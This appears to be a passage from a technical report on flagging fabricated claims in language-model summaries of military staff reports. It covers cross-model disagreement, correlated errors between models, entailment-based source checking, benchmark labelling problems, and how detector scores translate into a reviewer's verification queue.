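Suppose the first model answers "30 tonnes" twice, while one of four answers from other models is 30 tonnes and the other three are 20. If identical answers have a similarity of 1 and different ones 0, AU is 0, TU is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and EU is also 0.75. Resampling the first model alone would not have flagged the claim. Since AU and EU always add up to TU, the software can rank claims by TU alone. AU and EU then show whether the first model's answers differed from each other or from those of the other models.

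The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. For a fair comparison, each method got ten answers, either all from one model or two from each of the five. The mixed set had a higher average AUROC on every task, with the largest gains (0.13 to 0.15) on HotpotQA, conversational questions and German-to-English translation. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters graded the answers in these experiments, so its mistakes affect these figures. On short factual questions, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o's answers and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

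The gain from comparing models came on answers where resampling a single model fails to reveal errors. Among the 5% of answers on which the first model varied least, other models still disagreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones.

Disagreement between models was a better guide to errors on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Hamidieh and colleagues explain that if each model is good at different questions, one model's correct answer disagrees with the others' wrong answers, and the check raises a false alarm. News summaries caused a related problem because good summaries of the same article can differ. This is another reason to compare single claims rather than whole summaries.

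### Two models and 400 claims

The first model got 40 of the officer's 400 claims wrong. Suppose the second model repeats 24 of those errors and is wrong on 36 claims that the first got right. The comparison flags every claim on which the two models differ. The right-hand column shows the same calculation with only four repeated errors.

| | 24 repeated errors | 4 repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 16 | 36 |
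| Correct claims flagged | 36 | 36 |
| Total flagged | 52 | 72 |
| Fabrications missed | 24 | 4 |
| True-positive rate | 40% | 90% |
| Precision | 31% | 50% |

All the misses are errors the models share, and all the false alarms are errors only the second model makes. With four repeated errors, the officer would need six hours to verify all 72 flagged claims. If she checks a random 60 in her five hours, she should find about 30 fabrications, nearly twice as many as in the other case.

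Chance would also produce four repeated errors. A second model that errs on 10% of claims, independently of the first, errs on four of the 40 claims the first model got wrong and 36 of the 360 it got right. In the left-hand column, the second model repeats 60% of the first model's errors, so agreement between the two is poor reassurance. Of the 348 claims on which they agree, 24 are fabrications, or 7%, against a base rate of 10%. With four repeated errors, the figure falls to about 1%.

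A correlation coefficient expresses the same difference on a scale where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. If the first model errs on a share p₁ of claims, the second on p₂, and both on p₁₂, then

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

We assume that the second model is right wherever it contradicts one of the first model's errors. In the left-hand column, p₁ is 0.10, p₂ is 0.15 and p₁₂ is 0.06, so r is about 0.42. In the right-hand column, r is 0.

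### How often models make the same mistake

The pessimistic column is close to what researchers find for some pairs of leading models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had models choose the better of two replies. The errors of leading commercial models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Google's Gemini models (0.40), so using a second provider made almost no difference. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one (one that anyone can download and run). Choosing between two replies is a different task from stating a fact, so the match with the officer's example is only suggestive.

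*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest measurement of how often two models pick the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one collection of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if wrong choices were random. In another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. These figures don't directly give the share of errors that a comparison misses, because they cover only the questions both models get wrong. If the second model is wrong on 30 of the officer's 40 fabrications and repeats the first model's answer on 60% of those, the comparison misses 18 of the 40, or 45%.

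More capable models share more of their errors, at least on multiple-choice tests. In the collection of 71 models, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer to about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Based on a regression by Kim, Garg and colleagues, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%. Having the same developer added only two percentage points.

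Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models, with a measure that corrects for the fact that accurate models agree often simply by being right:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would both be right on 81% of questions, and the similarity measure κ excludes this expected overlap. Each model was compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and κ still rose with accuracy. Models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

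The cause is less clear. Similar training text is an obvious possible cause, but none of these studies isolates its effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which studied rough numerical estimates, lists shared training text, the way questions are built and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. An audit of the key found too few mistakes for them to be the main cause. Models of the same family were not clearly more alike than others in this study.

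Adding more models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In the same study, the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. A set of n estimates whose errors have correlation r is worth as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates, so 30 estimates from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions, far more than correlations between pairs of models would predict. Keeping only one model per provider did not remove the gap. The 3% estimate is based on only 22 such questions across two test sets. Comparing answers still flags a question that every model gets wrong if their answers differ. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that 37 models all got wrong. Across these questions, the share of models that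 chose the most common wrong answer ranged from about a quarter, as chance would produce, to all of them.

Intelligence reports also contain forecasts, and different models' errors overlap even more on these. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. If three models all predict that a brigade will withdraw, a reviewer should therefore treat their agreement as little more evidence than one model's prediction.

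### Can redundancy guarantee reliability?

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts by adding spares. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, apply this idea to language models. The authors work for the software vendor Lyzr, and the title refers to a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. Their system splits a job into small actions, has several models perform each action, and takes the majority answer. If n models err independently with probability p, the chance that at least half err is

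P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n/2 (rounded up) to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k models out of n. For p = 5%, five models give an error rate of about 0.12%. The paper reports 3.4 defects per million for 13 models. The formula in fact gives about one.

The mathematics is sound if the errors are independent, but measured errors aren't. Patel and colleagues include a formula for correlated errors, in which the majority's error rate is at most

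(1 − ρ)P + ρp

where ρ is the correlation. They put ρ at about 0.08 for models of different families. Even then, the second term alone is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, or 4,000 defects per million. The true rate could be lower, since this is an upper limit, but the proof no longer guarantees 3.4. With the 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured between leading models, the limit is about 21,000 per million, compared with 50,000 for a single model.

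The paper nevertheless concludes that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra mistake, because its formula for the greatest tolerable ρ actually gives 1 − ρ. With the algebra corrected, the limit for 13 models is about 0.00005.

The reported results also don't show whether the models err independently, because the paper's appendix calculates the defect rates with a formula that assumes they do. The rate of contested votes suggests that they don't. If five models erred independently on 5% of actions, two or more would err on the same action about 2% of the time. The system had contested votes on about 11% of actions, so disagreement is probably concentrated on difficult or ambiguous ones. The paper acknowledges that voting cannot correct a bias that all the models share.

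A split vote among models is still useful to a reviewer. In one of the paper's cases, five models split three to two over how severe a security problem was, and the disagreement prompted a human review. For redundancy to help in this way, the models only have to disagree on some of their errors.

### A stronger or weaker second model

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested many pairs of models in which the second was more accurate. The table shows four of these pairs on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. "Lead" is how much more accurate the second model was, in percentage points.

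| First model | Second model | Lead | AUROC, agreement with second model | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M | Qwen 7B | 47.5 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 270M | Llama 1B | 18.6 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama 1B | Llama 3 8B | 18.8 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B | 10.1 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The two middle rows have nearly the same lead but very different results. A second model has to be good in its own right, not just better than a poor first model. In the last row, where both models are fairly capable, the second model adds little beyond resampling.

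The same paper tested a signal that takes less compute because the second model doesn't generate an answer. The software runs the first model's answer through the second model and records the probability that the second model assigns to each token. This signal did better than agreement for some pairs of models and worse for others, and it requires access to the second model's token probabilities.

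An office will usually write its drafts with the best model it has, so its second model will often be weaker. Hamidieh and colleagues found that even a second model less than half the size of the first improved on resampling. However, a weaker second model causes more false alarms. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed that a judging model underrates models more accurate than itself, because it marks their correct answers wrong wherever its own answer is wrong.

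Suppose the officer chooses a weaker open-weight model that repeats only eight of the 40 fabrications but gives wrong answers on 72 of the correct claims. The comparison flags the other 32 fabrications along with those 72 correct claims. If she checks 60 of the 104 flagged claims at random, she will find about 18 fabrications, hardly more than the 16 she finds with the stronger model, which repeats 24. The weaker model is clearly better only if she has time to check more claims.

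### What a disagreement reveals

If a question has one right answer and two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. In the example with 24 repeated errors, the first model is right on 36 of the 52 disputed claims. An officer who always adopted the second model's version would remove 16 errors and add 36, raising the total number of errors from 40 to 60.

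Adding more models to a vote doesn't reliably correct errors that the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote did not always select it. Models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Hidden Clones* (2026) describes how this happens in a set of 17 models that answer questions about images. Five belonged to one family, and when they made the same error, they could outvote the best model's correct answer.

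The reviewer still has to consult the source, but a disagreement between models can narrow her search. If one model gives 30 tonnes and the other 20, she knows which figure to check.

### Choosing models on a closed network

Staff on a restricted network can compare only the models that their organisation has approved. The three models on GenAI.mil come from different companies, but all are leading commercial models, the group whose errors overlapped most in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Comparing one of them with an open-weight model might work better, and an organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending text outside.

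A panel of only open models can also work. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared the consensus of three open models with repeated answers from a single model. The consensus was correct on 70.5% of a set of olympiad problems, compared with 65.4% for the single model, and on 45.2% of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 43.8%. The open panel came within about two percentage points of the paper's default panel of four models. These tests measured how often the consensus was right, which is related to, but not the same as, how well disagreement exposes errors.

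Models with different product names can make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a Llama model for images and its text-only relative gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was more than 99%, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. Before relying on a pair of models, a staff section could run both on old reports with known errors and count how many of the first model's errors the second repeats.

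## Testing each claim against its source

An entailment check can catch errors that a model repeats in every sample or that several models share, because it compares the draft with the source document instead of comparing answers with each other. If the source report limits the northern bridge to 20 tonnes, a draft that gives 30 is wrong even if other models would also write 30.

The software splits the draft into claims, searches the source for relevant passages, scores how likely each passage is to entail each claim, and combines the scores. The basic rule is

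support(c) = max over passages d of P(d entails c)

so a claim gets the score of the one passage that supports it best. *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper that introduced a small checking model of the same name, uses a yes-or-no version in which a sentence passes if at least one document supports it. The rule rests on two assumptions: a single document contains all the evidence for a claim, and the claim makes sense without the sentences around it. Both can fail in a staff report.

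### One sentence, three claims

Suppose the officer's draft contains this sentence: "Engineers closed the northern bridge on 12 March because flooding had damaged three of its piers." The source has three relevant passages:

- A: "On 12 March the engineers closed the northern bridge because of damage to its piers."
- B: "Divers found damage to two piers of the northern bridge."
- C: "Flood water caused the damage to the northern bridge's piers."

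The draft has the right date and cause but the wrong number of piers. The scores below are invented too.

| Claim | A | B | C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date: engineers closed the northern bridge on 12 March | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Number: three of the northern bridge's piers had damage | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Cause: engineers closed the northern bridge because of flood damage | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.42 |

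With a cut-off of 0.5, the check passes the date and flags the number and the cause. The flag on the number is correct, but the flag on the cause is a false alarm. The evidence for the cause is split between passage A, which gives the reason for the closure but does not mention the flood, and passage C, which mentions the flood but not the closure. The check scores the claim against each passage separately. If the software joined A and C into one passage, a good scorer would give the claim a passing score.

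The check can also combine the three results into one score for the sentence. With the average, 0.57, the sentence would pass despite its false number. The lowest score, 0.31, is a better choice because one false claim makes the sentence wrong. FActScore, a method from 2023, reports the share of a text's facts that a source supports. That share is useful for rating a model, but a reviewer who has to correct the text needs the three results separately.

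### Splitting the text

A language model usually splits the text into claims. *MiniCheck* gives the example of an interview summarised in one sentence. In that sentence, airlines blame weather and labour problems for disruption, and experts disagree. It contains four claims: airlines blame the weather, airlines blame labour problems, experts reject the weather excuse, and experts reject the labour excuse. The third claim is false, because the expert in the interview accepted the weather excuse and rejected only the labour excuse.

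The main reason to split sentences into single facts is to show the reviewer where to look, since splitting does little to improve detection. *MiniCheck* reports that splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy as a checker by 0.3 percentage points and lowered that of the paper's own best model by 1.4 points. The sentences typically held two to four facts each, so splitting required two to four times as many checks.

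Splitting a draft into separate claims can remove the context a claim depends on. Suppose the draft contains the sentence "It reopened on 20 March," where "it" means the northern bridge, and the source contains the sentence "The southern bridge reopened on 20 March." If the claim is checked without the sentence before it, it matches the source and passes, although it is false.

The usual remedy is to have a language model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, here as "The northern bridge reopened on 20 March." In the *MiniCheck* experiments, GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of claims, depending on the dataset, but none of the checkers became more accurate on average. This is probably because the test supplied the relevant document with each claim, so a checker could usually guess what "it" meant. The researchers still expect rewriting to matter where software must first find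 the document. However, if the model fills in the wrong bridge, it turns a correct claim into a false one before the check begins.

### Finding the passage

If the search misses the passage that supports a true claim, the claim looks fabricated. Had the source's author written "crossing N2" instead of "the northern bridge" in passage A, a search for the bridge's name might not have retrieved the passage. Without it, the highest score for the date would fall from 0.97 to 0.04. A flag can therefore mean that the search failed, and a reviewer who reads only the retrieved passages will not discover this.

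Retrieving more passages reduces that risk but makes the check more likely to pass a fabrication, because the rule takes the highest score and one mistakenly high score is enough. If a scorer wrongly accepts a fabrication on 2% of passages, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts the fabrication on at least one of 20 passages is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

The number of comparisons also grows quickly. *MiniCheck* reports that the biographies in FActScore's test contain 26 to 41 facts each, in only 110 to 150 words. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography. At five passages per claim, the officer's 400 claims would take 2,000 comparisons.

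The rule also ignores passages that contradict a claim. Suppose a log has a morning entry that a bridge is open and an evening entry that it is closed. A draft that reports the bridge as open passes, because the morning entry fully supports it. *MiniCheck* treated "contradicts" and "does not mention" as the same verdict because contradictions were rare in its data. Military reporting is full of corrections and updates, so a check for it should also give the highest contradiction score and show the reviewer both the supporting and the contradicting entries.

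### Reading the passage correctly

Even with the right passage, a scorer has to detect small differences. Changing two piers to three alters only one word, and so does removing "no" from "Divers found no damage to the deck", which reverses the sentence's meaning.

*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) sorted the mistakes of models acting as fact-checkers. In 47.1% of them the model missed a fine detail of the statement, and in 36.8% it misinterpreted the evidence. Over-generalisation accounted for 8.8% and numerical errors for 7.3%. Because the last figure is a share of all mistakes, it would be small in any test with few numerical claims, so it doesn't show that checkers are good with numbers.

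### Four families of scorer

Trained entailment models are classifiers like the one in SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant. Much of their early training data consisted of single sentences, but the sources they check are long. SummaC (2022) handles this by comparing small pieces of the source with small pieces of the summary. AlignScore (2023) was trained on 4.7 million examples.

Small models can be trained specifically to test a claim against a document. The training data for one such model, MiniCheck, includes documents written by GPT-4 in which a fact follows only from two sentences taken together. It also includes versions with one of those sentences missing, so the model had to learn to combine evidence and to detect when half of it was absent. Training needed only 35,000 examples, including about 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset.

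The software can also use a large language model as a judge, prompting it with the document and the claim to determine whether the document supports the claim. Embedding similarity, the fourth approach, measures how close the claim and the source are in meaning by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent them.

*MiniCheck* compared the first three families on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of ten datasets of claims that human annotators had marked as supported or unsupported. It scored each checker by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims the checker rejects and the share of supported claims it accepts. Guessing scores 50% on this measure.

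| Scorer (April 2024) | Family | Balanced accuracy | Cost of the 13,000-item test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC (ZS version) | Trained entailment model | 67.9% | $0.85 |
| AlignScore | Trained entailment model | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck (largest version) | Small dedicated checker | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Large model as judge | 74.1% | $165 |
| GPT-4 | Large model as judge | 75.3% | $107 |

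The small checker nearly matched GPT-4 at less than a four-hundredth of the cost, and it can run on an organisation's own machines. It was trained only in English, so an office that works with foreign-language sources would have to test it separately.

None of these scores is high. A checker that caught 75% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 25% of correct claims would have a balanced accuracy of 75%, and on the officer's summaries it would flag 30 fabrications along with 90 correct claims. LLM-AggreFact is also easier than her job in one respect, because its datasets do not require a checker to combine evidence from several documents, so a high score is weak evidence of how well a checker would do on a summary that draws on ten reports.

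### Newer checkers, and who reports the scores

Large models have since become better judges. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested them in December 2025 on the 11 datasets then in LLM-AggreFact and on one further task. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, OpenAI's o3 82.1 and GPT-4.1 83.0. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 76.8 when it answered directly and 84.4 when it first reasoned at length, which suggests that letting a judge reason is worth the extra computation. These averages are not directly comparable with the 2024 table because the tasks differ.

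Average scores hide large differences between kinds of text. GPT-4o scored 86.9 on one dataset but 62.3 on a set of news summaries. An office that summarises reports should look at results on summaries before the overall ranking.

Si and colleagues also built a checker, FaithLens, with 8 billion parameters. Its developers, some of whom work for the company DeepLang AI, report that it beats GPT-5.2 and o3 on these tasks at much lower cost. Unlike MiniCheck, FaithLens gives an explanation with each verdict. During training, the developers rewarded explanations that helped a weaker language model reach the correct verdict. This is a reasonable stand-in for clarity, but an explanation that helps such a model may not help a person.

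Much of this field involves commercial interests. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, an undated post by the maintainers of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, ranked Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B first. Bespoke Labs, a company, built that model using a proprietary method of preparing training data. The maintainers also wrote the original *MiniCheck* paper. Since 2023, another company, Vectara, has ranked language models by how often they fabricate, using its own detector, HHEM, so HHEM's mistakes affect the ranking. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, describes that work and a second leaderboard, which Vectara started because of limitations in current detectors.

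The wording of the question can matter as much as the choice of judge. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a judge model, Jev, on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. Jev's AUROC was 0.79 with a general question and 0.88 with one written for the task. The paper also describes a false alarm. A model adopted a false detail that the testers had planted, then withdrew it as a mistake in its final reply. Jev still gave that reply a doubt score between 0.61 and 0.78, apparently because the question could be read as covering the earlier error.

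A judge can even rank claims in the wrong order. In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), three of six detection methods, including a judge, gave correct answers higher doubt scores than wrong ones. The answers came from very small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, so this may not happen with the models that staff use. Running the judge on a few dozen already verified claims would easily reveal the problem. If it went unnoticed, the reviewer would spend her five hours on the soundest part of the text.

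### Why similar meaning is not support

Embeddings take little compute and are good at finding passages on the right subject. They are a weak test of whether a passage supports a claim, because two claims that differ in a single figure, such as the number of damaged piers, have nearly the same embedding.

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, measured how much this matters using a check that combined three equally weighted scores: embedding similarity, the output of an entailment classifier, and the share of words with no close match in the source. The cut-off was set by conformal prediction, in which the researcher takes a sample of known fabrications, several hundred in the larger tests, and picks the score that 95% of them exceed. If new fabrications resemble the sample, the check will flag about 95% of them, but the method doesn't guarantee any limit on false alarms. Sinha calls the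 share of fabrications flagged "coverage", which here means the true-positive rate.

| Test set | Origin of the wrong answers | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3's errors in biographies | 96.5% | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Errors by six language models | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| HaluEval | False answers by ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |

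The check was close to perfect on swapped answers. On HaluEval, however, it flagged every correct answer and missed about 5% of the wrong ones, which is worse than flagging every answer.

Sinha presents this as a contrast between artificial and real errors, but HaluEval is a poor example of real ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, point out that HaluEval's creators instructed ChatGPT to write false answers. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned a model that told HaluEval's right and wrong answers apart almost perfectly, so the two must differ in some way that Sinha's scores did not detect. RAGTruth is better evidence for Sinha's conclusion, because its models made their errors without being told to. The false-positive rate there was nearly as high, although the test included only 65 correct answers.

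Like embeddings, the entailment classifier alone flagged every correct answer on HaluEval. A combination of two such classifiers flagged 57% of them. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, flagged 7% of the correct answers but caught only 67% of the wrong ones. Sinha estimated that if the combined score's cut-off were loosened until it also caught 67% of the wrong answers, it would flag about 78% of the correct ones. The judge's advantage therefore does not come from leniency. For triage, embeddings are best used to find relevant passages, and a stronger scorer to check claims against them.

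### Long sources and faulty answer keys

Giving the scorer the whole document avoids the risk that a search will miss the relevant passage, but it works less well as documents grow. Chen and colleagues, at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, built a test called TRIVIA+ from 3,224 answers that language models gave to questions about supplied documents. The documents average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Human annotators found fabrications in 35% of the answers.

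Their main measure was F1, which combines precision (P) and the true-positive rate (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is 1 for a perfect check and falls sharply if either precision or the true-positive rate is low. For example, a Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge had a precision of 0.60 and a true-positive rate of 0.82 on TRIVIA+, which gives an F1 of 0.69.

| Check | F1, source under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
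|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on labelled examples | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Five thousand characters is only about two pages, and many staff reports are longer. The judge's score dropped the least, and newer judges' scores may drop even less. Part of the drop could also occur because F1 depends on how common fabrications are, which may differ between short and long documents.

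Claims are much easier to check against a short, complete source. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) had language models write about its author's life, then tested whether other models could find the errors by comparing the text with his biography. The best judges reached an F1 of 0.93. The test is narrow because it uses only one person's biography, but it suggests that models judge well when all the evidence fits in the prompt.

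People found the long documents hard too. After two rounds of training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, rising to 89% when two agreed. Chen and colleagues therefore collected between two and six labels for each sentence. A lone reviewer who compares a claim with a long report will also make mistakes, even when the check has flagged the right claim.

Because human labels are so expensive, many developers use labels from a language model instead. On TRIVIA+, only 74.9% of such labels were correct. When Chen and colleagues used them to score a judge that had been given a few worked examples, its F1 was 0.93. Against the human labels, the same judge scored 0.69. The judge probably made many of the mistakes found in the language model's labels, so those mistakes were counted as correct. Labels with simulated human errors did not inflate scores nearly as much.

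Before trusting a detector's published score, a buyer should ask who labelled the test and whether the errors in it occurred naturally. Chen and colleagues examined 23 earlier benchmarks, and none met all seven of their criteria. For instance, FaithBench, a 2025 collection of summaries by newer models, has human labels and natural errors but no long documents.

FACTS Grounding, a widely cited benchmark, uses models as judges, but it ranks the models that write answers, not the models that check them. Google DeepMind (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each judge answers to 1,719 requests and averaged their verdicts, which does not remove errors that all three share. Google DeepMind (2025) later announced a larger suite, whose overall "FACTS Score" averages four benchmarks. One of these benchmarks tests how well models answer trivia from memory, so the overall score does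 not specifically measure how well a model sticks to a document.

### Checking numbers by rule

A simple program can check numbers by extracting every figure from the draft and looking for it in the source, which may catch changed digits that scorers overlook. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, Li and Liu (2026) used this kind of detector on summaries of financial texts written by several versions of Mistral 7B. Two annotators then marked a sample of the summaries, and Li and Liu counted the errors on which both agreed.

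The detector missed only one of 88 invented amounts with a currency sign, such as "USD 1.3 billion", but 34 of 73 (46.6%) without one, such as "3.3 billion". A faulty rule seems a likelier cause than the inherent difficulty of verifying amounts, which is Li and Liu's explanation. Of the 34 misses, 32 came from summaries of texts that contained no absolute amounts. Any such amount in the summary had to be invented, so these errors should have been the easiest to find. For the half of the full test that used such texts, the detector reported no errors of this class for any of the three main models.

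A reviewer might still have found many of the missed amounts. The two main fine-tuned models also invented sums with currency signs in at least 90% of their summaries of such texts, so most of those summaries would have been flagged anyway. Someone who reads only the statistics is more likely to be misled, because they could conclude that a model never makes this type of error.

The same detector raised false alarms when a summary gave a correct figure in an unexpected format. In six of its seven false alarms about currency sums, a model had copied the source's value faithfully. A number check for military reports would have the same problem with miles and kilometres, or with local time and Greenwich time, unless it converted them first. With those conversions, the check is a useful addition to an entailment scorer because it takes little compute and makes different kinds of mistakes.

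### What a supported claim can still get wrong

An entailment check assumes the source is correct, so it passes claims drawn from a false report like Curveball's. It also flags a true claim if the model corrects an error in the source, such as changing a misprinted date of 12 May to 12 March. That flag is still useful because it leads the reviewer to the mistake in the report.

Several passages that support a claim may all depend on the same source. For example, three reports may all repeat one phone call from one diver. The basic rule records only the best match, and a version that counted matches would make the problem worse by treating the repetition as extra evidence. Someone has to trace where each report got its information.

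The check cannot detect omissions, because it examines only the claims in the draft. Suppose the draft leaves out the source's statement that one lane of the northern bridge will reopen on 14 March. Every claim in the draft can still pass, and a commander who relies on it may send a convoy on an unnecessary detour.

Li and Liu report an extreme case in which one version of their model had a lower rate of invented currency sums than another, 64.6% against 82.5%, partly because it summarised so little. On the synthetic test texts, it repeated one sentence until it ran out of space. Much of what it repeated was faithful to the source, but it left out the rest of the source. Google DeepMind guards against this in FACTS Grounding by disqualifying answers that fail to address the request, however accurate they are.

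Software can look for omissions by reversing the check, splitting the source into claims and testing whether the draft supports each one. But a good summary leaves out most of its source, so the reversed check would list hundreds of missing details, and the reviewer would have to decide which of them the commander needs.

The check is also a poor test of reasoning. A strict scorer flags sound conclusions that no passage contains, such as the earlier one about the brigade's fuel. A lenient scorer may pass them, but it may also pass "The enemy probably sabotaged the bridge" if the source includes an officer's speculation that they did. Researchers use different standards. Si and colleagues count a claim as faithful if a generic reader would agree that it is true according to the document, which is looser than requiring it to follow logically. Whichever standard the scorer uses, it measures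 how close a conclusion is to the text, so an analyst still has to judge whether the evidence justifies "probably."

### Citations that come after the claim

A citation can support a claim even though the model never used the cited document. In some systems, the model first writes from memory, and software then searches for documents that match what it wrote. Suppose the model gives the northern bridge a limit of 30 tonnes because that is a common figure for such bridges in its training data. The software finds a report that also gives 30 tonnes and cites it. The claim passes the entailment check, and the citation is accurate.

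The same can happen even when the model has the document. One of Li and Liu's fine-tuned models wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries, whatever the source contained. If a company's operating cash flow really had been USD 1,011 million, the figure would have been correct and supported by the source, even though the model had not taken it from there.

A reviewer checking a single claim may not care how the model arrived at it. This matters more when she uses a run of accurate citations to decide how far to trust the rest of the draft, because a lucky match is not evidence that the model read the source. A search for matching documents is also biased towards agreement. For a claim of 30 tonnes, it can return the one report that gives that figure and leave out two newer ones that give 20.

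A reviewer can directly test whether a model is using its source by changing a figure in a copy of the document, say from 30 tonnes to 26, and asking for a new summary. If the new summary still gives 30, the model did not take the number from the document. This is too slow for every claim, but an office could try it on a few documents before adopting a system that supplies citations.

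## Turning scores into a review queue

Each of these checks gives every claim a number, but someone still has to decide which claims the officer verifies, and in what order. We assume for now that she judges every flagged claim correctly and finds no errors anywhere else. Real reviewers sometimes misjudge flagged claims and sometimes find errors in unflagged ones, but the assumption lets us isolate what a check contributes.

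### One check at two base rates

The check in the officer's example has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and 10% of her 400 claims are fabrications. Suppose the check stays the same but a better model writes the drafts, and only 2% of the claims, or eight, are fabrications.

| | 10% base rate | 2% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrications flagged | 24 | 4.8 |
| Correct claims flagged | 36 | 39.2 |
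| Total flagged | 60 | 44 |
| Precision | 40% | 11% |
| Verifications per fabrication found | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Fabrications left unflagged | 16 | 3.2 |
| Share of unflagged claims that are fabrications | 4.7% | 0.9% |

Fabrications fell by 80%, but flags fell by only about a quarter, because most flags are now false alarms. A long list of flags is therefore weak evidence that a draft is bad.

With π for the base rate, TPR for the true-positive rate and FPR for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

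precision = (TPR × π) / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π))

At a 2% base rate, this gives 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098), or 11%. The rule is easier to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is a fabrication by TPR / FPR, which is 6 here. Odds of 1 to 9 become 6 to 9, and odds of 1 to 49 become 6 to 49. For half of the flags to be right at a 2% base rate, the ratio would have to be 49. With a true-positive rate of 60%, that means a false-positive rate of about 1.2%. As drafting models improve and fabrications become rarer, a check has to raise fewer false alarms to keep the same share of its flags correct.

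*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on reviewing the answers of language models, gives a matching formula for the errors that remain in the part nobody reviews. If b is the share of claims reviewed, then

remaining error rate = π × (1 − TPR) / (1 − b)

For the first column, the remaining error rate is 0.10 × 0.40 / 0.85, or 4.7%. Once the base rate and the number of reviews are fixed, the true-positive rate determines the remaining error rate, so a vendor who advertises both is giving the same evidence twice. The remaining error rate may also be low mainly because few claims were wrong to begin with. In the second column, 98% of the claims were correct before the check ran.

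### Why AUROC does not settle the matter

AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking, but the officer reads only the top. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting two neighbouring items in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking. If the officer reads the first 60 claims, swapping those at positions 60 and 61 can determine whether she sees a fabrication, while swapping those at 350 and 351 doesn't change what she reads.

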